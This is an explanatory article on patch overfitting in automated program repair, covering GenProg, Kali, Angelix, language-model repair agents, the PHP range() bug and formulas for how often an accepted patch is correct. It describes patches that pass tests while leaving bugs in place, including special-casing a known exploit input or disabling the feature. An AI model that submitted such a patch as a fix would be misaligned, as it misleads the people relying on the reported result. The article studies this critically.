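# Patch overfitting: machine-written fixes that pass their tests and are still wrong

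## What program repair does, and how a fix that passes its tests can be wrong

Automated program repair is software that changes a program's code to remove a fault, without a person writing the change, which is called a patch. Research tools that could repair ordinary programs began to appear around 2009, and language models now do much of the work. The methods have little in common, but the usual test of success has stayed almost the same. The tool runs the program's tests and accepts the patch if they pass.

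A test checks a program on one input. Most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so a patch may pass every test and still be wrong on an input no one tested. Researchers call this patch overfitting, after the statistical term for a model that fits its data too closely and predicts badly on new data. When a programmer reviews each patch and catches the bad ones, overfitting mostly wastes the programmer's time. It is a harder problem for security holes. Attackers can exploit a hole until it is fixed, which is a reason to skip the review, and they look for exactly the inputs the tests left out.

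### The repair loop

*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard workflow in three phases. The workflow starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. Fault localisation identifies the code most likely to be responsible. Patch generation produces candidate changes to that code. Patch validation runs the tests on every candidate and discards those that fail.

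GenProg, the best known of the early tools, needs the program's source code, some passing tests that represent the behaviour to keep, and a failing test that represents the bug. It runs the tests, records which statements each one executes, and treats statements that only the failing test reaches as the main suspects. It then makes variants of the program by deleting a suspect statement, or by inserting or substituting a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program. It compiles and tests the variants, keeps those that pass more tests, and mutates and recombines them for another round, a method known as genetic programming. The search ends when a variant passes every test or time runs out.

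Nothing in this procedure represents what the program is for, so it can accept a patch that deletes a feature if no test exercises that feature. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes later re-checks that found most patches from GenProg and two related tools deleted features in this way.

Other tools of the same period used logic instead of search. Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions in Java programs, runs the tests and works out what value a suspect condition would need to have in each run. A solver then constructs a condition that meets these constraints. The resulting patch passes the tests by design, but the constraints don't cover its behaviour on other inputs.

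A language-model agent also does localisation, generation and validation, but in whatever order the model chooses, and often several times over. In the usual arrangement, described in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), a surrounding program called the harness lets the model run shell commands and edit files, and sometimes browse the web. The model receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix. It searches the code, reads some files, makes an edit, builds the project, runs a test, reads the error message and edits again. The loop stops when the model declares the task done or reaches a step limit.

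An agent's main advantage over GenProg is that it can read bug reports, comments and documentation, which may state what the code should do on inputs that no test covers. Agents can also write their own tests, and some systems depend on this. Agentless, which runs localisation, repair and validation as fixed stages, generates a test that reproduces the reported problem when it doesn't have access to the developers' tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a new test can rest on the same reading of the bug report that produced a broken patch. If the model has misunderstood the report in this way, the broken patch will pass the new test.

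For this reason, Wu and colleagues separate tests that a system had access to during the repair from held-out tests, which evaluators kept back until it had finished. Held-out tests are better evidence because the system could not tailor the patch to them.

### What a security repair starts from

When the fault is a vulnerability, a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability, usually takes the place of the failing test. The 112 past bugs that Le and colleagues collected from 84 open-source projects give a fair picture of what else a repair system has to work with. Each bug comes with a written report, either a message on the project's issue tracker or a formal security advisory, and with the project's regression tests, which developers run after any change to check that everything that used to work still does. The 25 bugs in C and C++ programs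 also come with a crash trace from AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks around a program's memory accesses and halts the program when an access is invalid.

The trace gives the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. This helps locate the failure but is much less useful for finding its cause. For example, code in one file may miscalculate a buffer's length, causing code in another file to write past the buffer's end. The trace points to the write, so a system that edits the line at the top of the trace can stop the crash without correcting the length calculation.

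PoCs also differ in how much they reveal about a bug. For the C and C++ bugs, most were binary files or blobs of text, which show little more than that some input crashes the program. For the Go and Rust bugs, they were short programs that call the vulnerable function, so a reader can see which function is at fault and how a caller expects to use it.

Whatever its form, a PoC tests only whether the crash stops. A crash detector recognises one kind of bad outcome and contains no information about what the program should do instead. Le and colleagues list some ways to stop the crash without fixing the bug. A patch can skip the code path that crashes, switch off the feature that contains it, or recognise the PoC input and handle it as a special case. A leaderboard that counts how many PoCs no longer cause a crash gives each of these patches the same score as a proper repair.

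### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A patch is plausible if it passes every test used to accept it, and correct if it removes the fault for all inputs and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. An overfitting patch is plausible but incorrect.

These definitions depend on what a program's developers intended, and nobody has a full list of that. Zhang and colleagues take the developers' own fix as the standard and count a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to that fix. This is workable, though it can be too strict if evaluators apply it literally. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' version, and some of those changed a different part of the program. Even a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not necessarily wrong if the requirements don't specify that behaviour.

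Yu and colleagues divide all possible inputs of the faulty program into I_bug, the inputs on which it misbehaves, and I_correct, the inputs on which it already behaves properly. A perfect patch repairs every input in I_bug and breaks none in I_correct. A patch can fall short through incomplete fixing, repairing only some of I_bug, or through regression introduction, breaking some of I_correct. They call a patch with only the first defect A-overfitting, one with only the second B-overfitting, and one with both AB-overfitting.

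Yu and colleagues give a toy example of a function f that should add 1 to any whole number from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from every other whole number. Its condition is written as x > 0 and x < 5, but the upper limit should be 8, so I_bug consists of 5, 6 and 7. The function has four tests, f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8 and f(10) = 9, and only the test on 7 fails. They observe that a solver could satisfy all four tests by changing the limit to 10. Other wrong conditions that satisfy them are easy to write.

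| Condition for adding 1 | f(5) | f(6) | f(7) | f(8) | f(9) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 5 (faulty original) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | fails the test on 7 |
| 0 < x < 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | correct |
| 0 < x < 5, or x = 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | incomplete fixing |
| 0 < x < 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | regression introduction |
| 0 < x < 5, or 6 < x < 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | both defects |

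All four changed conditions pass all four tests, so a tool that uses only test results has no basis for choosing the correct one.

The obvious remedy is more tests, but each test needs an expected answer from an oracle, the general term for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right. Tools that generate tests automatically often use the program's current output as the expected answer. Yu and colleagues give the example of a calculator that subtracts instead of adding whenever its first number is 10. A test generated from that program would require 10 plus 8 to equal 2, so a repair tool would have to preserve the bug to pass it.

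For security patches, it helps to divide the failures more finely. A patch may remove only part of the fault, or it may break behaviour that people rely on. It may open a new vulnerability, which Yu's scheme counts as a regression, but an attacker can exploit it, whereas an ordinary regression only inconveniences users. Or it may be fragile, blocking the one attack its maker knew about while leaving the root cause reachable by another route.

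Fragility is a form of incomplete fixing, and it is worse for a vulnerability than for an ordinary bug. If a spreadsheet program miscalculates on a thousand rare inputs and a patch repairs 990 of them, users will run into the error far less often. But an attacker searches deliberately for inputs that work, so ten remaining ways to take over a machine may be about as useful as a thousand, provided the attacker can find one.

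Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) but breaks a small part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability. That seems too strong as a general rule. If attackers are already using the published PoC and have nothing else, a patch that stops it delays them, even if the patch is flawed. But false assurance is a real risk, because a project that believes it has fixed a vulnerability will probably stop working on it.

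### The PHP range() bug

One of the 112 bugs shows how two patches can look alike to most oracles and still differ in a way that matters to users. PHP is a programming language used mainly for websites, and its built-in function range() returns a list of evenly spaced values between two endpoints. According to the function's manual page, two strings (pieces of text) normally give a sequence of characters, any other permitted pair gives numbers, and the numbers are floating-point if either endpoint is. So range(9.9, '0'), which takes a number and a string containing a digit, is a valid call and should count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one.

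Bug GH-13094 made PHP's range() crash on some pairs of endpoints with different types. According to Le and colleagues, PHP stores a number with each value to mark its type, and range() treated both endpoints as strings if their type numbers added up to at least twice the number for "string". A pair with no strings could also pass this check if one type's number was below that of a string and the other's was above it. The function then tried to read text from a value that was not text, an error called type confusion, and the program crashed. The proof of concept in their dataset is range(9.9, []), whose second endpoint is an empty array.

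PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check for endpoints that are not strings and sent mixed pairs to the code that handles numbers. Le and colleagues compare this with a second, more defensive patch, which leaves the faulty arithmetic in place but raises an error just before the dangerous read if either endpoint is not a string. A reviewer in a hurry might prefer the second patch because it is local and looks careful. But it makes range(9.9, '0') raise an error where PHP should return a list.

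Le and colleagues run every patch through four oracles in turn. The last is the developer's test, which the project's developers added with their fix.

| Oracle | What a pass shows | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The program still compiles and links | pass | pass |
| PoC | The known crashing input no longer crashes it | pass | pass |
| Regression tests | Behaviour that existing tests cover is intact | pass | pass |
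| Developer's test | Inputs close to the bug give the intended result | pass | fail |

Only the developer's test separates the two patches, because it calls range(9.9, '0') and compares the output with an exact list of values.

PHP's own records differ from this account about which input triggered the bug. The changelog for version 8.3.3 lists it as "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault" (a crash from an illegal memory access). According to the manual, range() has rejected arrays with a type error since version 8.3.0. On that evidence, the legitimate call, range(9.9, '0'), itself caused the crash, and range(9.9, []) may not have been the natural way to trigger the bug.

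This changes how the patch is classified under Yu's scheme. If range(9.9, '0') worked before the repair, the defensive patch introduced a regression. If it crashed before and raises an error afterwards, the input was already in I_bug and the patch fixed it incompletely. The changelog points to incomplete fixing. It also suggests why the regression tests did not catch the problem, since a suite that PHP passed before the repair could not have included a call that crashed PHP.

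The PoC oracle would not have detected the difference even with range(9.9, '0') as its input. Le and colleagues wrote their PoC scripts to report a failure only when the crash linked to the vulnerability occurs, and to ignore ordinary errors. That rule is sensible because a program should often reject malicious input, but here it would have accepted a patch that wrongly rejects valid input.

A developer's test covers only a finite set of inputs, so a patch can pass it and still be wrong elsewhere. Wu and colleagues warn that the test may also depend on an interface or error message specific to the developers' solution, in which case a different but valid repair fails it. Passing a wrong patch is called false acceptance, and failing a correct one is called false rejection. A stricter oracle often reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection. In the PHP case, the manual shows that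 the defensive patch is wrong, because it documents the behaviour the patch removes, but many projects have no such documentation. A developer's test also arrives with the developers' fix, so there isn't one for a vulnerability that nobody has repaired yet.

A system that patches new vulnerabilities without human review therefore has to judge its patches by the weaker oracles and whatever tests it can write itself. Its measured success rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a tool attempts 100 vulnerabilities, 50 of its patches pass the available checks, and 30 of those are correct. It has solved 30 per cent of the problems, which is the sort of figure benchmarks tend to report. Someone about to install an accepted patch without reading it needs to know the share of accepted patches that are correct, which is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent.

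Whether 60 per cent would be good enough depends on how soon attackers would exploit the hole if the patches waited for review, and on how much damage the 20 bad patches would do once installed. How often is an accepted patch correct, and how often would it have to be correct for installing it unread to do more good than harm?

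## Theory: why passing tests is weak evidence of a correct fix

How often an accepted patch is correct depends on how many of the candidates were correct and how many of the wrong ones pass the tests. Many wrong patches can pass because tests cover few of the possible inputs. Even a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than half a million years. A suite of a few thousand tests is therefore only a partial specification, which does not specify the program's behaviour on almost any input.

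Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* that a test suite can be weak in its inputs or in its oracles, which are the checks on the program's behavior. In one of their cases, a charting library crashed when it had no data to draw. A repair tool called jKali stopped the crash by making the drawing method return immediately, so it never drew anything. The tests passed because they checked only that no error occurred. Checking the drawing would have exposed the patch. In another case, a text-replacement function crashed on empty list entries, and a patch from the tool Nopol switched the main loop on or off according to an unrelated setting. That setting happened to be on in every test that had passed before and off in every test that had failed. The patched function gave the right output in all these tests, so only new inputs could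 have revealed the mistake.

### Correct patches among the plausible ones

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted how many wrong patches pass the tests in two repair tools, SPR and Prophet. Both tools apply a fixed list of edits to the statements most likely to be at fault. They search the same candidate patches, but SPR orders them by hand-written rules and Prophet by a statistical model of past human patches.

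The study used 69 real defects from eight open-source programs. For each defect, Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces by varying the number of suspect statements (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and turning two extensions on or off, which allowed more kinds of conditions and more replacement expressions. For 24 defects, at least one search space contained a correct patch. They ran both tools on every search space for those 24 defects, for up to 12 hours per run, and recorded every plausible patch.

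Long and Rinard found far fewer correct patches than plausible ones, which pass the tests but may still be wrong. For 15 of the 24 defects, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the most they found in any space was four. In the standard space of 200 statements with no extensions, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for programs other than PHP, of which 7 were correct. For PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the set.

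Prophet's total results across all the programs were worse with a larger search space, even though a larger space contains correct patches for more defects.

| Defects with a correct patch in the space | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 19 | 24 |
| First patch to pass was correct | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

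Part of the loss came from running time. The largest space held more than twelve times as many patch templates, and weak tests made each wrong patch slower to process. A wrong patch that passes has to run through the whole suite, but with a strong suite it may fail at the first test.

The rest came from blocking, which happens when a tool stops at the first passing patch and never reaches a correct one further down the list. The extension for conditions shows this effect almost in isolation. Adding it to the standard search space left the number of repairable defects at 19 and caused no extra time-outs, but raised the number of plausible patches outside PHP from 2,564 to 10,968. Prophet's first passing patch was then correct for 11 defects, down from 15.

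Prophet's 15 out of 19 is still a good result given how few plausible patches were correct, and it is explained by Prophet's ranking rather than by the tests. Outside PHP, someone reading the first ten passing patches for each defect would have found a correct one for five defects in Prophet's order and for about two in random order. A language model uses much more outside information than Prophet did. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios from this study apply only to the tools it examined.

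### The probability that a passing patch is correct

Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, and e the chance that a wrong candidate passes the tests. If every correct candidate passes, then a share c of all candidates is correct and passes, and a share (1 − c)e is wrong and passes. So the probability that a passing patch is correct is

c / (c + (1 − c)e).

Suppose 1% of candidate patches are correct (c = 1%) and 2% of wrong patches pass the tests (e = 2%). Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 198 also pass. The tests reject 98% of wrong patches, yet about two thirds of the 298 passing patches are wrong, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones 99 to 1.

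Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version in which the tests may also reject correct patches. False rejection further lowers the probability that an accepted patch is correct, since it removes correct patches from the accepted group and leaves the wrong ones in.

| Share of candidates that are correct (c) | e = 20% | e = 2% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 34% | 91% |
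| 20% | 56% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |

The formula gives an actual rate only after someone measures c and e for a particular system. But the table shows why a better model matters so much, because raising c from 1 to 50 per cent helps more than most improvements to a test suite could.

But e also depends on the model that wrote the answer. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using the original tests to accept answers and a much larger suite to judge whether they were correct. The share of wrong answers that passed the original tests rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, a much stronger one from 2024, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

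Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found on the same exercises that a stronger model's accepted answers were still more often correct. Both findings fit the formula. With Iyengar's two values of e, a weak model that is right 10 per cent of the time would have 88 per cent of its accepted answers correct, and a strong model that is right 90 per cent of the time would have 97 per cent.

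### What repeated attempts do

For some bugs, none of a system's candidate patches is correct, so c is zero and any patch that passes the tests is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and Iyengar counts 26 that none of 175 submitted systems resolved.

A system that keeps generating patches until one passes the tests will often accept a wrong one. If each wrong patch independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n wrong patches passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5 per cent for one patch, 23 per cent for five, 64 per cent for twenty and over 99 per cent for a hundred.

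In practice, a system can fix some bugs but not others. Suppose it is given 100 bugs. For 50 of them, half of its candidate patches are correct, and for the other 50, none are. Wrong patches pass the tests 5 per cent of the time, and the system accepts the first patch that passes.

| Attempts allowed per bug | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 87% |
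| 5 | 46 | 14 | 77% |
| 20 | 48 | 34 | 58% |

Going from five attempts to twenty adds about one correct patch and 21 wrong ones. After five attempts, the system has fixed nearly all the bugs it is able to fix, so almost all the patches it accepts later are for bugs it can't fix. A benchmark that counts only solved problems would still show a small improvement.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval. They drew 200 answers per exercise from each model, gave each accepted correct answer a value of 1, and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each accepted wrong one. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even when computing time was ignored. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the exercise. They note that the penalty could be well above 1 in security work,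 where a bug may be exploitable.

A repair agent uses failed tests to decide what to change, which can lead it to a correct patch or to one that merely passes. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models revised their patches for 449 tasks against model-written tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of passing patches rose from 229 to 251, and the number of those that failed held-out evaluation rose from 50 to 64. For GPT-4o, passing patches rose from 176 to 198, and the failures among them from 58 to 71. Each model gained a net 22 passing patches, and patches that failed held-out evaluation made up more than half of that increase.

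### When the patch and the test share an error

The 64 per cent figure depends on each wrong attempt having an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. If a model writes the same wrong patch every time, twenty attempts are no riskier than one, and 64 per cent is too high.

A passing test is even weaker evidence when the patch and the test share an error. Suppose a web server lets attackers read private files by putting "../", which means "go up one folder", into a file name. A model misreads the bug report and concludes that the problem affects only names that begin with "../". It writes a patch that blocks those names and a test that tries one of them. The test passes, but an attacker can still put "../" in the middle of a name.

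Suppose a share m of wrong patches are certain to pass because the test contains the same misreading as the patch, and the rest pass with probability e₀. Then e = m + (1 − m)e₀. With e₀ = 2% and m = 25%, e is 26.5%, and for a system with c = 50%, the share of accepted patches that are correct is 79%, compared with 98% when m = 0. Writing more tests from the same reading of the report lowers e₀, but e cannot fall below m.

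In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced such errors on purpose by inserting a false statement into programming tasks, for example that a list was sorted, and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. Each model wrote 64 candidate programs, along with tests to choose between them. In three Qwen models, the share of tests whose inputs contradicted the statement fell by 10 to 19 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. When the researchers removed the statement from only the test-writing prompt, the tests less often led to a wrong program being chosen when a correct one was available.

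In the main comparison, extra tests from the same source raised the share of correct choices only from 77.0 to 78.0 per cent. A check that did not depend on the false statement raised it to 81.8 per cent. The researchers planted the errors and used fairly small models, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how often it occurs in real repairs.

The faulty program can also mislead the test writer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that wrote a test requiring the wrong answer after reading a broken text-comparison function, but wrote one requiring the right answer after reading the correct version.

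Other tests miss the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks an agent ran during 110 repair tasks, then reran them on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46 per cent also passed on the faulty code. Such a check may catch a regression, but a patch that changed nothing would also pass it. In 24 per cent of the runs where the agent received no extra feedback, every passing check it collected was of this kind.

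### Stronger tests and formal specifications

Better tests lower e directly. For three of the PHP defects that Long and Rinard studied, the suite rejected every wrong patch the tools tried. A formal specification, which states the required behaviour in mathematical terms, can go further, because a proof applies to every input the specification covers. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so repeated attempts don't carry the same risk as with tests.

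In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified without a specification. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0 per cent of issues. The researchers then had other models search for inputs on which a patch failed and the developers' fix succeeded. Patches for only 58.2 per cent of issues passed both checks. About 32 per cent of the patches that passed the tests failed the second check, though some of these may be acceptable alternatives to the developers' fix.

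When the researchers supplied a formal specification, patches for 94.0 to 96.2 per cent of issues passed the hidden tests, depending on the proof system. For 93.6 to 95.0 per cent of issues, there was also a proof, and the patch matched the proved code. The proofs rely on assumptions about the surrounding program, and the researchers tested those assumptions but did not prove them.

The system that wrote those specifications also had the advantage of being able to see the developers' fix and tests. For an unfixed vulnerability, someone has to write the specification from the bug report. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications this way, its success rate on the hidden tests stayed between 83.8 and 85.6 per cent, about the same as without them. Only 56 per cent of its specifications passed a separate audit, and the most common defect was that they left out part of the required behaviour.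 A patch can be proved to satisfy such a specification and still get the omitted behaviour wrong.

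## Re-checks of patches from the early repair tools

For several years, researchers judged repair tools mainly by how many bugs a tool could patch so that the tests passed. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, at about $8 each. AE's developers later reported repairing 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair's developers, who replaced GenProg's genetic search with a random one, reported repairing all 24 of the defects they tried. In 2015, two research groups checked whether such patches were correct and found that most were not.

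### Rerunning the published patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the published patches, rebuilt the patched programs and compared their output with the correct output for every input in the original test suites. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one of those inputs, so they were not even plausible.

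The errors were in the test harness, the scripts that ran the tests and recorded the results. The script that tested PHP was written in PHP, and the harness ran it with the patched copy, so a patch could damage PHP badly enough to crash the test script. The harness checked only part of the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. That part was zero after such a crash, so the harness counted the crash as a pass. GenProg's results contained 196 patches for 28 PHP defects, but only 29 of the patches, for 5 defects, passed the tests when they were run correctly.

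For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero, not the image itself. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 implausible libtiff patches. Qi and colleagues believed that libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. Such a check may be good enough for a programmer trying to write a correct fix, but an automated search will accept any edit that makes the program exit with code zero.

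The researchers then read each remaining patch in context and compared it with the developers' fix. For every plausible patch they judged wrong, they wrote a test that it failed.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) summarises these results as an overfitting rate of 92 to 98 per cent. That range matches the share of all attempted defects that ended without a correct patch, including those for which the tool found no plausible patch. Of the defects with a plausible patch, 80 to 89 per cent had no correct one, which is the figure that matters to someone installing accepted patches. Qi and colleagues concluded from the projects'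 change logs that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs.

Two of the four researchers, Long and Rinard, had built the competing tools SPR and Prophet, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the team published its new tests, so anyone who doubts a verdict can check it by running the patch against them. The re-check was possible only because GenProg's developers had released their patches and scripts. The developers of another well-known tool, PAR, did not supply theirs despite repeated requests.

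Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test harness, added their new tests and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced wrong patches. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. They added two more tests to exclude these, and GenProg then found no patches. It could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the program, and for most of these defects no such edit was correct. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space.

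### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

Many of GenProg's patches looked complicated, but 104 of the 110 plausible ones had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one early return or exit. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how much of the tools' success came from deletion alone. Kali can remove a line or block, make a condition always true or always false, or make a function return early. It tried fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect and found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as each of the other tools. For two of those three, the developers' own fix also just deleted an if statement.

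Several of the wrong patches turned ordinary defects into security vulnerabilities because no test simulated an attack. One defect in libtiff was a badly written check against integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a wrong value. The test suite contained a case where the check rejected something it should have allowed, but none where the check was needed. The tools removed the check, which reopened CVE-2006-2025, an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run their own code. In the program fbc, the patches removed an overcautious check that had prevented a buffer overflow.

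A deletion patch can still help a programmer who reads it. Kali often changed the same line or function as the developers, so its patches pointed to the fault. *E-APR* (2020) cites a study of deletion patches in which 95.8 per cent of the cases with an overfitting patch revealed a test-suite problem that mattered to developers.

ClearView, an older security tool, did much better than the general-purpose ones. It monitored a program during normal use and learned conditions that always held. When an attack broke one of them, ClearView patched the running program to enforce the condition. A hostile team attacked Firefox through ten vulnerabilities, and ClearView's patches stopped nine of the attacks. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct. The patched browser also handled 57 harmless web pages that were new to ClearView. ClearView only had to keep the program running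 safely, which is a narrower aim, and it used information from normal runs that a test suite does not contain.

### Held-out tests on student programs

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, ran a controlled experiment instead of reading patches. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

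Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. The researchers produced the other by running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to exercise every branch, on the instructor's solution. They gave a repair tool one suite and used the other as held-out tests. They tried GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) on the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests and passed others. To vary coverage, they supplied a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests, and ran each tool 20 times in each condition.

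Each tool patched nearly 60 per cent of the programs at least once. The median patch from either tool passed every test it had been given but only 75 per cent of the held-out ones. Patches made with more of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out suite, although the relationship was weak. The origin of the tests had a larger effect. Patches made with KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches made with the instructor's tests did on KLEE's.

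For example, one of the median programs failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using KLEE's six tests, GenProg produced a function that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests has such an input, 2, 0 and 1, and its third number happens to be the median. For 8, 6 and 2, the patched function returns 2 instead of 6. The patched program failed two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the original.

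Another run of GenProg on the same program, with a different random seed, added the missing case. The resulting function is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues call some of its leftover equality checks incorrect, but when two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. Both patches passed all six of KLEE's tests.

TrpAutoRepair's patches often made a program worse if it already passed most of its tests. This is a concern for deployment, because released software usually passes nearly all its tests and has more working behaviour to lose. Smith and colleagues also ran up to 20 patched versions of a program side by side and took the most common output, but with good tests this brought no significant improvement because the patches were too alike.

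The students also overfitted. They could resubmit as often as they liked, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. Many of their final versions still failed held-out tests. The median student fix did slightly better than the median patch from either tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the students had a written description of the task and the tools did not. The students were beginners, so the comparison does not show how professional programmers would have done.

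### Tools that derive patches from logical constraints

GenProg and similar tools guess at edits, which might have explained their failures. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested tools that instead construct an expression from logical constraints, as Nopol does. They used Angelix with its own method of constructing expressions and with two substitutes, CVC4 and Enumerative, as well as an older tool, SemFix. The programs were 651 entries from programming contests and a subset of the same student exercises. For the contest programs, the tools received the tests that contestants could see, and the organisers' private tests were held out.

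| Tool | Overfitting patches, student programs | Overfitting patches, contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |
| Average of the four rates | 81% | 73% |

Later papers often reduce these results to "73 to 81 per cent", which hides how much the tools differed. In both this study and the one by Smith and colleagues, a patch counts as overfitting if it fails any held-out test. The rates in the table are the share of patches that failed at least one such test, whereas the 75 per cent that Smith and colleagues reported is the share of held-out tests that the median patch passed.

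Le, Thung and colleagues found that the size of the test suite made little difference to overfitting. On the student programs, Angelix overfitted 84 per cent of the time with a quarter of the tests and 79 per cent with three quarters. The results for the contest programs fit that conclusion less well, since all four tools had a lower overfitting rate with the full suite than with three quarters of it. The contest programs had only about 3 visible tests each, against 40 held-out ones, so losing even one visible test could matter.

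### How many patches a developer has to read

In *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024) asked how much trouble overfitting causes a developer who reviews the patches. They ran ten tools under the same conditions on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java programs. After three hours, 155 bugs had at least one plausible patch. The median number of different patches per tool and bug was 2, so a developer could usually read two patches and either find a correct one or establish that there was none. Petke and colleagues conclude that the problem "might not be as bad as previously thought".

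The median conceals a long tail. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, give the mean from the same experiment as 6.71, so some bugs had many more patches. If a tool produces N patches, of which K are correct, and a developer reads n of them in random order, the chance of meeting at least one correct patch is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

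where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct patch among two, reading both is certain to find it. With one among twenty, reading two finds it 10 per cent of the time.

The result is encouraging for supervised repair, provided the developer can recognise a correct patch, but much less so if nobody reads the patches. If one of two patches is correct, a system that installs one at random is wrong half the time. Petke and colleagues measured how many patches a developer would have to read, and even a short list can consist entirely of wrong patches.

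### What each method of checking can miss

A reviewer who compares a patch with the developers' fix can notice a fault that no existing test would reveal, as Qi and colleagues did with the deleted overflow check. But the verdict depends on how well the reviewer understands the program, and the reviewer has often built the tool under evaluation. Three tools produced the same patch for one Defects4J bug. One tool's developers called it correct, another's called it overfitting, and the third's were unsure. Outside experts judged it overfitting. After exchanging emails with Ye and colleagues, the two teams that had doubted the patch agreed that it was correct.

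Ye and colleagues checked such verdicts on a larger scale. They gathered 638 patches from 14 tools, generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' fixed versions, and counted a patch as overfitting if it behaved differently from those versions on any test. Of the 257 patches that their makers had called correct, 160 were identical to the developers' code apart from formatting and comments. The generated tests marked 16 of the other 97 as overfitting. Ten of those 16 were wrong, and their makers agreed.

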